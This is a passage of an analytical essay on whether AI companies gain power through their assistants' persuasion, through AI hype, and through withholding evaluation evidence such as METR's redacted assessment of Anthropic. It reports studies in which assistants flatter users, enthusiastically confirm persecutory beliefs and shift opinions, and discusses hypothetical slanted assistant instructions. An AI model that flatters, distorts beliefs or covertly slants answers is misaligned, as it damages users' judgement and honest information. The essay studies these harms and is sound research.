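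In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 answered, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI models' effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

If a 12.9-point effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, only about a thousandth of a point would remain after ten months. But 1.9 points remained, so most of the change seems to fade early while a small part lasts. This comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments.

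Regular use of AI could influence people again before the earlier effect fades. Suppose someone has one conversation a month that moves them 9 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect remains by the next. Their total shift is 9 points after the first conversation, 9 + 3.6 = 12.6 after the second and 14.0 after the third. It levels off at 9 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 15 points. This assumes that every conversation works as well as the first, but people may tire of the argument or get close to the end of the scale.

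There is little evidence to check that assumption. *Talk2AI* (2026) observes that studies often measure attitudes immediately after a single exposure, and provides more than 30,000 conversational turns from repeated sessions, which should help researchers see whether the effect weakens with repetition. But taking part in sessions arranged by researchers differs from habitually asking an assistant about everything. A better test would randomly assign people to assistants with different standing instructions and follow those people for a year.

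### From opinions to actions

People's opinions and actions do not always change together. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Across two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other.

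Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the AI's effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with its effect on petition signing (a correlation of 0.05). Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already did.

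An investigator who relied on opinion polls could miss AI's effect on politics. If an AI assistant encouraged opponents of AI regulation to write to their legislators and said nothing to supporters, legislators would receive more letters against regulation while public opinion stayed the same.

The effects of an action can also outlast the influence that caused it. In the contest with human persuaders, an AI model got people to give Save the Children an average of 14.7 pence more from a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The charity still had the first donation, and a vote likewise counts even if the voter changes their mind a week later.

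### Changes in what people want

If a person supports liability less because they now think it would bankrupt small companies, but cares about injured people as much as before, their beliefs have changed rather than their aims. To show that AI has changed what someone wants, a study has to separate the person's aims from their view of the facts, which most persuasion experiments do not attempt.

The nearest experiment is a small one reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). On a nine-point scale, 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the first rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. The low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and the high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes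 were still present two weeks later.

The design makes persuasion hard to separate from ordinary drift, because the chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would have moved anyway. People who give an unusually high or low rating once tend to give a less extreme one the next time. Ratings in the neutral conversations stayed level, but they averaged 5.4, so highs and lows there could have drifted towards the middle and cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out drift as the explanation, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have settled whether it caused the change. Also, a person who judges the manager less harshly may simply have thought of an innocent reason for the promotion.

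In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real use instead, having AI models classify 1.5 million conversations that people held with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentically their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Transcripts rarely reveal what a person values, so they mostly measured the potential for these harms, which is present when, for example, a user hands moral judgements over to the assistant.

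About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as someone acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written for them ("it wasn't me"). They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no case of distorted value judgements.

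That last result is weak evidence that assistants don't change people's values, because people whose values have changed may see nothing to complain about, unlike those who regret taking an assistant's advice. The percentages are also approximate. The classifier came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, so it could often confuse "moderate" with "severe".

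The assistant most often distorted beliefs by enthusiastically confirming what users already thought, including that family members or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. This may seriously harm the user, but it does not move users in general towards anything the developer wants. The finding is therefore better evidence that assistants can damage people's judgement than that companies are using them to gain power.

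### What happens when an influence is removed

Some of the best evidence about what people would believe without perception shaping comes from an experiment on Chinese internet censorship. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited students at two Beijing universities in 2015 and gave a random subset 18 months of free access to a tool for reaching blocked websites. For the first four months, they also encouraged some students to read foreign news, first through newsletters and then with quizzes that paid $2.50 for answers found on the front page of *The New York Times* in Chinese.

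| | No encouragement | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 185 students, the comparison group | 328 students, whose views hardly differed from the comparison group's |
| Tool | 313 students, who read almost no blocked news | 650 students, who read blocked news and changed their views |

Just over half of the students who received only the tool activated it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news sites. Students who received both the tool and the encouragement kept reading after the payments stopped. By the end, they rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. They were no more likely to protest, but the share planning on graduate study abroad was 13.5 percentage points higher than the 21.1% among the other students. Their plans to leave may reflect gloomier beliefs about the economy. They also came to consider living in a democracy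 more important, which is closer to a change in what they wanted.

If Chen and Yang had handed out only the tool, they might have concluded that censorship made no difference to the students' opinions. But besides blocking websites, censorship had led most students to underestimate the value of the blocked news. As Yang told the American Economic Association, researchers have to think about the demand for information as well as the supply. Researchers could make the same mistake in a trial that lets users switch off an AI assistant's slanted instructions. If few users do so, researchers will learn little about the slant's effect, so they must make sure that people see the alternative answers.

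The encouraged students were still under some influence, because they were now reading an American newspaper. Some of their new beliefs were also no more accurate than the old ones. They predicted that Shanghai's stock index would end 2017 at about 3,046, while the other students, who had less information, predicted around 3,363 on average. The index closed at 3,307, closer to the second prediction. The experiment is strong evidence that censorship affected what these students thought, but it can't establish what they would think under no influence at all.

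### Hidden opinions and unformed ones

Students might also have hidden their real opinions out of fear. Before the experiment, Chen and Yang tested for this with a method called a list experiment. Some students saw four harmless statements and reported only how many they agreed with. Others saw the same four plus a fifth saying that they completely trusted the central government. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the fifth statement, without revealing any one person's answer. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.3, for example, the share would be 30%.

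By this method, 69.7% of students did not completely trust the government. When the researchers asked directly, the figure was 68.9%, so there was little sign that students were hiding distrust.

Anonymous surveys help detect anticipated reactions, because people who keep quiet for fear of a powerful actor may speak honestly in private. Surveys alone can't detect perception shaping, because a person whose view of liability came from a slanted assistant will give the same answer in private as in public. But if private and public answers match, and people's views change once they see new information, shaped or missing beliefs are a better explanation than fear. Chen and Yang's results fit that pattern.

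Deliberative polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is another way to estimate what people would think with better information. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. Suppose support for developer liability rises from 40% to 60% among participants, and from 40% to 42% in a similar group that was not invited. Information and discussion then account for about 18 points of the participants' 20-point rise.

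Those 18 points would not show that AI companies had been holding support down, since most people may never have thought about liability. The evidence for this would be stronger if views changed more among people who had been randomly assigned to use a slanted assistant. The organisers also have power, because they choose the briefing material and the experts. They should let both sides review the material, and keep participants from preparing with the assistants under investigation.

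### From one conversation to a whole electorate

A large effect on each person who asks can be a small effect on the public. Suppose 60% of voters use an assistant, 10% of those users ask about liability, and the answers move them 9 points:

average shift = 0.60 × 0.10 × 9 = 0.54 points

The average falls to 0.22 points if 40% of the effect remains after a month, and to 0.08 if 15% remains after ten months. The 9-point figure is also on the high side, because it is close to what models achieved when researchers told them to persuade. If ordinary answers moved people by 1 point, the average shift would be 0.06.

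A small average shift can still decide a close vote. Suppose, as a simplification, that a 9-point shift means nine in every 100 people who ask change sides. Out of 100,000 voters, 6,000 ask and 540 switch. That would turn a result of 50,500 to 49,500 into a narrow win for the other side.

The effect also depends on whether different assistants lean the same way. Suppose four assistants have equal shares of users, and each raises or lowers support for a policy by 9 points among the users who ask about it.

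| How the assistants lean | Size of the average shift | Chance if each leans independently |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same way | 0.54 points | 12.5% |
| Three one way, one the other | 0.27 points | 50% |
| Two each way | 0 | 37.5% |

Over many issues, four independent assistants would produce an average shift of about 0.20 points in either direction. If their answers always matched, the shift would be 0.54 points on every issue, even though no assistant had become more persuasive. An investigator should also compare groups of users, because a two-against-two split among the assistants leaves the overall average unchanged while moving the groups 18 points apart.

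Models share some slants, such as overestimating pay for AI jobs. If similar training text is the cause, these slants may have a large effect on the public without anyone necessarily holding power through them.

A company with many users can produce matching answers on its own. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes a hypothetical provider that makes its assistants more soothing in political conversations. The change might dampen anger about policing but not anger about taxes, because the training data labelled the two kinds of anger differently. This example closely fits the third face of power, since some users might never form a grievance. Measuring this effect would require asking people before and after the change to say in their own words what bothers them.

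Companies could also gain power when rival campaigns use the same models. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their study of expert persuaders, even if campaigns had equal access, a developer could still favor one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

### Where persuasion becomes power

Teachers, friends and newspapers often change people's minds, usually without dominating them. Whether an AI assistant is different depends partly on the reasons it gives. Lukes hesitated to call rational persuasion power because listeners are free to accept or reject the reasons they hear. That freedom means less if they cannot judge those reasons. In the experiments with expert persuaders, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt deceived (a correlation of 0.05).

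David Rand, a co-author of both the *Nature* and *Science* papers, told AIhub that accurate claims can also mislead by omission. An investigator can test for this by supplying the missing facts. Suppose an assistant's answers lower support for liability by 9 points, and support recovers by 7 points once users read what the answers left out. If the same facts raise support by only 1 point among people who never used the assistant, most of the original shift depended on the omission.

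A hidden aim is another sign of power. People discount a salesperson's praise for a product, but they can't discount an assistant's answer in the same way if they don't know that its developer told it to avoid a subject. A fall in persuasion after disclosure doesn't by itself prove manipulation, however. In the ChatGPT experiment on economic questions, the researchers told the model to be truthful and to argue for the view most economists hold, yet warnings of political bias still made it less persuasive. People may have rejected good reasons because they distrusted the source, and a company's opponents could exploit that distrust. The investigator should therefore make the same disclosure to people who read a slanted answer and to people who read a fair one, and count the result against the developer only if persuasion falls more for the slanted answer.

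Dependence makes both problems worse, because someone who relies on one assistant has little to compare its answers with. The Transmitter describes experiments in which people trusted flattering models more, were more likely to return to them, and often called them "objective". Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A developer that trains on user approval could therefore increase dependence without meaning to. Even if the assistant's answers are fair today, dependence gives the developer a way to influence users later. Useful measures include how often users check an answer elsewhere and how easily they can take their stored history to a competitor.

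Finally, the investigator can tell people what changed their views and ask whether they stand by the change. The participants in Williams-Ceci's experiments kept their new attitudes after a debriefing, but most did not realize they had been influenced, so this is poor evidence of an informed choice. Chen and Yang's students provide better evidence. About 23% of those given both the tool and the encouragement paid to renew their access when the free subscription ended, though some may have wanted it mainly for entertainment or social media.

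People's endorsement of their own views is never conclusive, because successful perception shaping would also leave them content with those views. Endorsement is stronger evidence after people have spent time with other sources. An investigator could tell users about the developer's instruction, give them a competitor's assistant for a month, and then ask them again about liability. Comparing them with a similar group that heard about the instruction but kept the original assistant would show how much of any change came from switching assistants.

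## Whether AI hype gives companies power

Companies can also influence people through what their executives tell investors, reporters and lawmakers about the future of AI. Critics dismiss much of this as hype, which here means claims about AI that go beyond the evidence available at the time. Whether a claim later comes true doesn't determine whether it was hype.

### How hype could confer power

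The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argues in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that AI hype gives companies power. Much of its case concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term that usually means AI able to match people at most intellectual tasks. According to the chapter *The AGI Mythology*, companies keep saying that AGI is close, and that if one of them doesn't build it, another will. The chapter argues that these claims attract investment, give governments an excuse to ignore the harm AI already does, and make other ways of solving problems look pointless. For example, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that people are not set up to cooperate on climate change. If legislators accept that AGI is the best hope of solving the problem, they have little reason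 to discuss limits on data centres' energy use.

Leaving those limits undiscussed would be agenda control. Convincing people that there is no alternative would be perception shaping.

AI Now similarly argues that warnings that AI could cause human extinction make flawed systems look all-powerful, encourage an arms race with China, and reduce the debate to whether AI development should speed up or slow down.

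Bahrami coined the word "AIgemony" for a related idea. Hegemony is dominance that people accept as common sense, and AIgemony is a form of it that people and AI systems produce together. It lets some people shape "dominant narratives", simple stories that serve particular groups but seem universal, such as the American Dream. The people who spread such a story may come to believe it themselves. Bahrami writes mostly about AI systems that create and personalise narratives, and he measures nothing, so his paper only indirectly supports the claim that executives' forecasts confer power. He also thinks AIgemony is unstable and may not benefit the elite, since people can use AI to check and challenge a story.

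The strongest opposing view is that executives were roughly right about how fast AI would advance. If so, their forecasts were a useful warning, and their companies are growing because customers pay for their products. Calling the forecasts hype could then keep AI off the agenda, because legislators who expect progress to stall will see little need for new rules. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* takes the milder position that some sceptics identify real problems, while others may underestimate the evidence that AI will transform society.

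Critics can also claim more than the evidence supports. AI Now wrote in 2025 that no profitable uses of AI were "even on the horizon". Anthropic has since reportedly told investors that it made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, though that figure excludes staff pay in shares (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

AI Now would reply that its objections hold "whether or not the technology even works well". That is a fair answer to someone who thinks useful technology cannot concentrate power, but it also means that showing a forecast was wrong doesn't show that it gave anyone power. An investigator should check separately whether the claims were inflated, whether the industry dominated news coverage, whether audiences believed the claims, and whether decisions changed as a result. A company can gain power without news coverage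 by persuading investors in private, but only if their decisions change.

### Were the claims inflated?

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared AI forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they said would happen in six months generally took six to 18 months. The table gives some of the forecasts he checked.

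| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
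| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

These results are strong evidence that experts and the public had not believed exaggerated forecasts. They are weaker evidence about company leaders, because most of the detailed comparisons concern other people's forecasts. Todd also had a stake in the result, since critics had accused him of falling for executives' hype in 2025. But he reports his own misses, and says his median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

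AI forecasts can look much less accurate if different ones are chosen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks only the most publicized predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true, the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions is a tiny sample, the website is anonymous, and it counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd gives credit for being close. But highly publicized predictions may matter more for power than accurate ones that few people hear, so an investigator should also weight each prediction by its audience.

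Anthropic's Amodei made another of the missed predictions in March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubted in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that this was true even at Anthropic.

People who score their own forecasts have to make similar choices. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described unusually fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that actual progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure averaged categories of prediction, and averaging individual predictions instead gave 75%. They later revised their estimate to about 75%. Neither figure suggests that the scenario was fantasy, though at 75% of the pace, an event it placed 24 months away would take 32.

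All these scores leave out claims too vague to check, such as predictions that AGI is near that don't define AGI. AI Now complains that the industry keeps changing what AGI means, and cites a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

Scoring also doesn't show what evidence a forecaster had at the time. AI Now cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. An executive who predicted AGI within two years was therefore disagreeing with most of the field. But researchers also expected AI to take decades to solve a famous mathematical problem, so disagreeing with them is weak evidence of hype. The executive may have seen results from unreleased models. To find out, an investigator would need the test results and internal forecasts the executive saw before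 speaking.

OpenAI's revenue provides a clearer example of a misleading claim, because the claim is about the present. Annualised revenue extends sales from a short period to a whole year, so sales of $4.2 billion in a month become about $50 billion. In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. In October, the Financial Times reported that the company had put the figure at close to $50 billion.

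Mills attributes the difference to sales through partners. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company that keeps $20. Anthropic can record $100 of revenue and $20 of expenses, while OpenAI would record only $80 of revenue. The higher figure for OpenAI was an attempt to count its sales Anthropic's way, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, but anyone who compared the $70 billion with earlier figures calculated OpenAI's way would have mistaken the change of method for growth. This is good evidence that the public got an inflated impression of OpenAI's revenue, but it does little to show that the company intended to deceive anyone.

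If the $100 billion for the two companies includes Anthropic's partner sales in full, the superforecasters were closer to the truth than they appear in Todd's comparison.

### Did the industry dominate news coverage?

In 2018, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism found that industry led the debate about AI in the British media. Other early studies, reviewed in *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), found that reporters wrote far more about productivity and efficiency than about ethics or regulation.

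Piper and Pearman's own study, from October 2026, found a different pattern in later coverage. They collected 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were mainly about AI and the rest were for comparison. Two language models identified the moral of each story, meaning the lesson a reader would draw from it. North American articles about AI stood out for morals involving risk, greed, exploitation and scepticism, and had fewer about progress or cooperation.

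North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to have a cautionary moral. When Piper and Pearman accounted for how negative the articles were in general, the gap fell to 5.0 points. About 33% of the North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 41% of the comparison articles from the same region. American and Canadian reporters may therefore write warily about AI mainly because they write that way about most things.

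These findings suggest that cheerful company announcements didn't dominate the news after ChatGPT appeared. They don't rule out that the industry dominated coverage in other ways, because Piper and Pearman didn't record whom the articles quoted. An article warning that AI could destroy humanity may rely entirely on an executive who is building it, and AI Now would count that as hype too. The study also ends before most of the forecasts that Todd scored.

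*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined which AI risks the news covers, using a language model to classify the harms described in 31,252 articles from six countries. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common. Right-leaning American outlets gave most attention to criminals and other malicious users, while left-leaning ones emphasised socioeconomic and environmental risks. So talk of AGI had not displaced coverage of ordinary harms. However, the researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they found, partly because of paywalls, so coverage in paywalled publications may differ.

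To test directly whether the AI industry dominates news coverage, investigators would record what prompted each article and who appears in it. Suppose company announcements prompted 120 of 200 articles, and only 30 of those 120 quote anyone who disputes the company's claims. The industry would then be choosing much of the subject matter, even if most of the articles were gloomy. Investigators should compare these figures with coverage of drug or car companies, since reporters often write about new products in any industry.

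### Did audiences believe it?

Few studies have measured whether the public believes claims about AGI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found almost nothing about AGI. Only 12.4% of the studies used survey experiments, which can show whether a message changes what people think.

Experts, at least, did not simply accept what AI companies told them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level when the forecast was made. Todd's evidence suggests that the experts discounted the companies' claims too heavily.

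The best experiments test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, and reading about catastrophe did not displace that concern.

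The experiments were large and preregistered, so they provide strong evidence about the immediate effect of headlines. AI Now's argument, though, is mainly about policy. A voter can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a committee that spends six of its ten hours on extinction has only four left for everything else. Bias could disappear from the hearings even if the public remained just as concerned about it. To test for distraction in a legislature, researchers would have to track how it spends its time, or ask lawmakers to divide a fixed number of hours between issues after reading different headlines.

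Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when campaigners discuss jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, AI Now overestimates how far warnings of extinction crowd out the public's other concerns, though such warnings could still influence a few officials and investors.

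### Did decisions change?

Investment provides the clearest evidence that claims about AI affect decisions. The Nasdaq index fell 1.25% on 8 October 2026, the day the lower revenue figure for OpenAI came out (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Shares in companies that sell computing power to AI developers fell much further. Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, lost 5.5%, and CoreWeave lost 8%. Share prices had opened lower that morning, so the report did not cause the whole fall, but they fell faster after it appeared.

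Investors had evidently been relying on the higher figure, or on the confidence it gave them. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* notes that such figures help justify enormous spending on data centres. It also reports that OpenAI was negotiating to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, or 28 times its corrected revenue. At the same multiple, the higher figure of $70 billion would have valued the company at $1.96 trillion. A $50 billion investment would then have bought about 2.6% of the company instead of 3.6%. An inflated revenue figure can therefore let a company's owners raise money while giving up less control.

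OpenAI probably didn't gain this advantage, because the people negotiating with it could see both figures. The Financial Times found the lower one in documents that OpenAI had shared with its backers. Ordinary shareholders in Oracle and CoreWeave were more likely to have relied on the higher figure.

The correction fits Bahrami's suggestion that dominant narratives lose force where people demand transparency and measurable results. Investors had a number they could check, and the public version was corrected within weeks. The claim that "AI is inevitable" includes no number to check, so it could influence decisions for years without anyone correcting it.

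The market's reaction to DeepSeek suggests that some companies' power depends little on hype. In January 2025, the Chinese developer released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost, which cast doubt on the claim that better AI always needs far more chips. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% in a day. But AI Now points out that shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose, and argues that companies with cloud services and popular products will gain whether AI gets cheaper or stays expensive. If so, their power comes mostly from what they own. Hype can still help them by increasing demand for their services, but AI Now's argument about infrastructure is more convincing than its argument about AGI talk, and doesn't depend on it.

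The evidence from government spending is weaker. AI Now says New York City spent millions of dollars on flawed AI for MyCity, the city's online portal for public services, and criticises the use of AI by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. Neither example shows that officials acted because of inflated claims. They may have wanted to save money or look modern, or tested a product badly. An investigator could look for companies' forecasts in the documents officials used to justify a purchase, and check whether similar cities that had not seen those forecasts bought the same kind of system.

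AI Now also describes the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s. Officials hoped it would produce new military capabilities and business opportunities, and feared that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed even by its own standards. It is good evidence that promises can attract public money even if they are never fulfilled, but AI Now does not identify any company that gained lasting power from it.

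The evidence shows that forecasts about AI reached officials, but does not show that they affected legislation. Redwood Research reports that Anthropic, in its March 2025 advice to the White House science office, said it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. To show that this forecast had an effect, an investigator would have to trace it into the government's plan, as they would a lobbying request. Senators also described AI as inevitable at the hearings Leach studied, but an effect on legislation would have to be shown there too.

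Forecasts of powerful AI may also lead to policies that companies dislike. AI Now says fears about AGI helped produce increasingly aggressive export controls, which reduced chip companies' sales in China. Amodei has used the speed of AI progress to argue for mandatory audits and waiting periods. Because the same prediction can attract investment to one company and lead to a ban that hurts another, an investigator has to check which decision a forecast changed and who benefited.

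### How a true forecast can control an agenda

Todd's results show that many advances arrived early, but not that they were inevitable. A forecast usually assumes that governments and investors will behave in a certain way. If a company predicts rapid progress, and investors respond by paying for the computing power that makes it possible, the forecast comes true partly because people believed it. Even then, it would be false to tell a legislator that nothing could stop AI.

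A company can also narrow the agenda by choosing which accurate forecasts to publicise. Suppose its researchers correctly predict that AI will speed up drug discovery, eliminate some office jobs and make fraud easier. Executives talk publicly only about drug discovery, and lawmakers spend the year on medical research. If lawmakers would have taken up jobs and fraud after hearing the other predictions, the company has kept those issues off the agenda, even though everything it said publicly was true.

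Hype in the form of a false forecast may give a company no power. If an executive predicts that AI will replace every lawyer within a year, and investors, law firms and legislators all ignore the prediction, the company gains no power from it. The prediction could even reduce the company's influence by making officials doubt its next warning.

A trial with legislative staff could separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of calling it inevitable. Researchers would randomly give 600 staff members one of three briefings on an AI bill: one with no forecast, one with a well-supported forecast of rapid progress, and one with the same forecast plus the claim that no law could change it. Each person would then list the policies worth considering. If developer liability was listed by 40% of the group with no forecast, 39% of the group with only the forecast, and 22% of the group also told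 it was inevitable, the claim of inevitability would be narrowing the options. If the figure was 22% in both forecast groups, the forecast itself would be responsible. The researchers would then have to determine whether staff had dropped liability for a good reason, such as a more urgent danger, or because the briefing left out forecasts that would have kept it on their lists.

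## When the body being studied controls the evidence

An investigator needs the internal results an executive had seen to judge whether the executive's forecast was hype, and the company decides whether to release them. Only X can see all the code that ranks its feeds, and only Calder knows every instruction it has given its assistant. Withholding such evidence makes power harder to measure. It can also be a form of agenda control, because it can keep lawmakers from learning about a problem and debating it.

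Companies and governments also keep secrets for good reasons, such as protecting medical records or unpatched security flaws. If an investigator treats every secret as suppression and every disclosure as public relations, no evidence could clear anyone.

### Checking a reason for secrecy

Four questions help distinguish legitimate secrecy from suppression. Has the body being studied given a reason for secrecy that is specific enough to show which material it covers? Has someone independent seen the material and judged whether the reason applies? Does the body release damaging findings as readily as flattering ones? Is there a date or event after which it will release the material it has withheld?

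To answer the third question, the investigator should set aside unpublished damaging results that describe unrepaired security flaws. Suppose a company publishes 18 of 20 flattering results (90%) but only six of 20 damaging ones (30%). If ten of the unpublished damaging results describe such flaws, the company has published six of the other ten, or 60%. The gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 30, but it still needs an explanation.

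### The evidence missing from METR's assessment

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent about 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and say whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers.

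The loss is serious because the published evidence supports a wide range of conclusions. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR's main benchmark analysis put the rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier one. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Readers can't tell from the benchmarks alone whether the rate of improvement has barely risen or almost tripled. METR used the hidden evidence to help it choose between these estimates, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

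Some redactions matter less. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it left out details of a checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. When asked about these redactions, Sato said that none of them affected the conclusions. An investigator should therefore ask which conclusions depend on the missing material rather than count the missing lines.

Anthropic's reason for withholding the details is specific and plausible. According to Brinsa, co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that outsiders would find METR's work harder to verify, but said the missing details had commercial value and could help rival labs speed up. Anthropic has also called for the whole industry to slow down, so withholding these details could serve public safety as well as its own profits, which makes its motive hard to identify.

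METR saw the redacted evidence, which is much better than nobody outside seeing it, but an evaluator with full access may still not decide what the public needs to know. METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. It had also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and said in that review that it had not considered whether leaving out non-public evidence was appropriate.

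The evidence on equal treatment is mixed. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, as reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

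Anthropic let METR publish these criticisms, which counts against a simple charge of suppression. It is also unclear which findings would make the company look good. A finding of faster progress might have pleased investors shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, but it might also have alarmed regulators. An investigator who accuses the company of misleading people therefore has to specify which audience it misled.

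Anthropic has given no end date for the redactions. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report in November. On 4 December, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, calling the redactions a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Anthropic could set an end date, because research methods lose much of their commercial value once rivals discover them.

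Byrne replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but pointed out that this doesn't rule out showing it privately to a parliamentary committee. He is right that Anthropic's stated reason concerns competitors, and a committee isn't a competitor. To refuse again, the company would need another reason, such as the risk of a leak.

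So far this is weak evidence of agenda control. The committee knows METR's main finding, and the redactions have given it something else to pursue. The case would be stronger if seeing the hidden evidence would have led members to propose a law they never considered. Someone with confidential access could judge whether it would have.

Companies can also influence the findings by choosing who evaluates them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company, and that Anthropic gives them deep access because it can't publish everything. But *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Investigators should therefore ask which evaluators a company turned away, and why.

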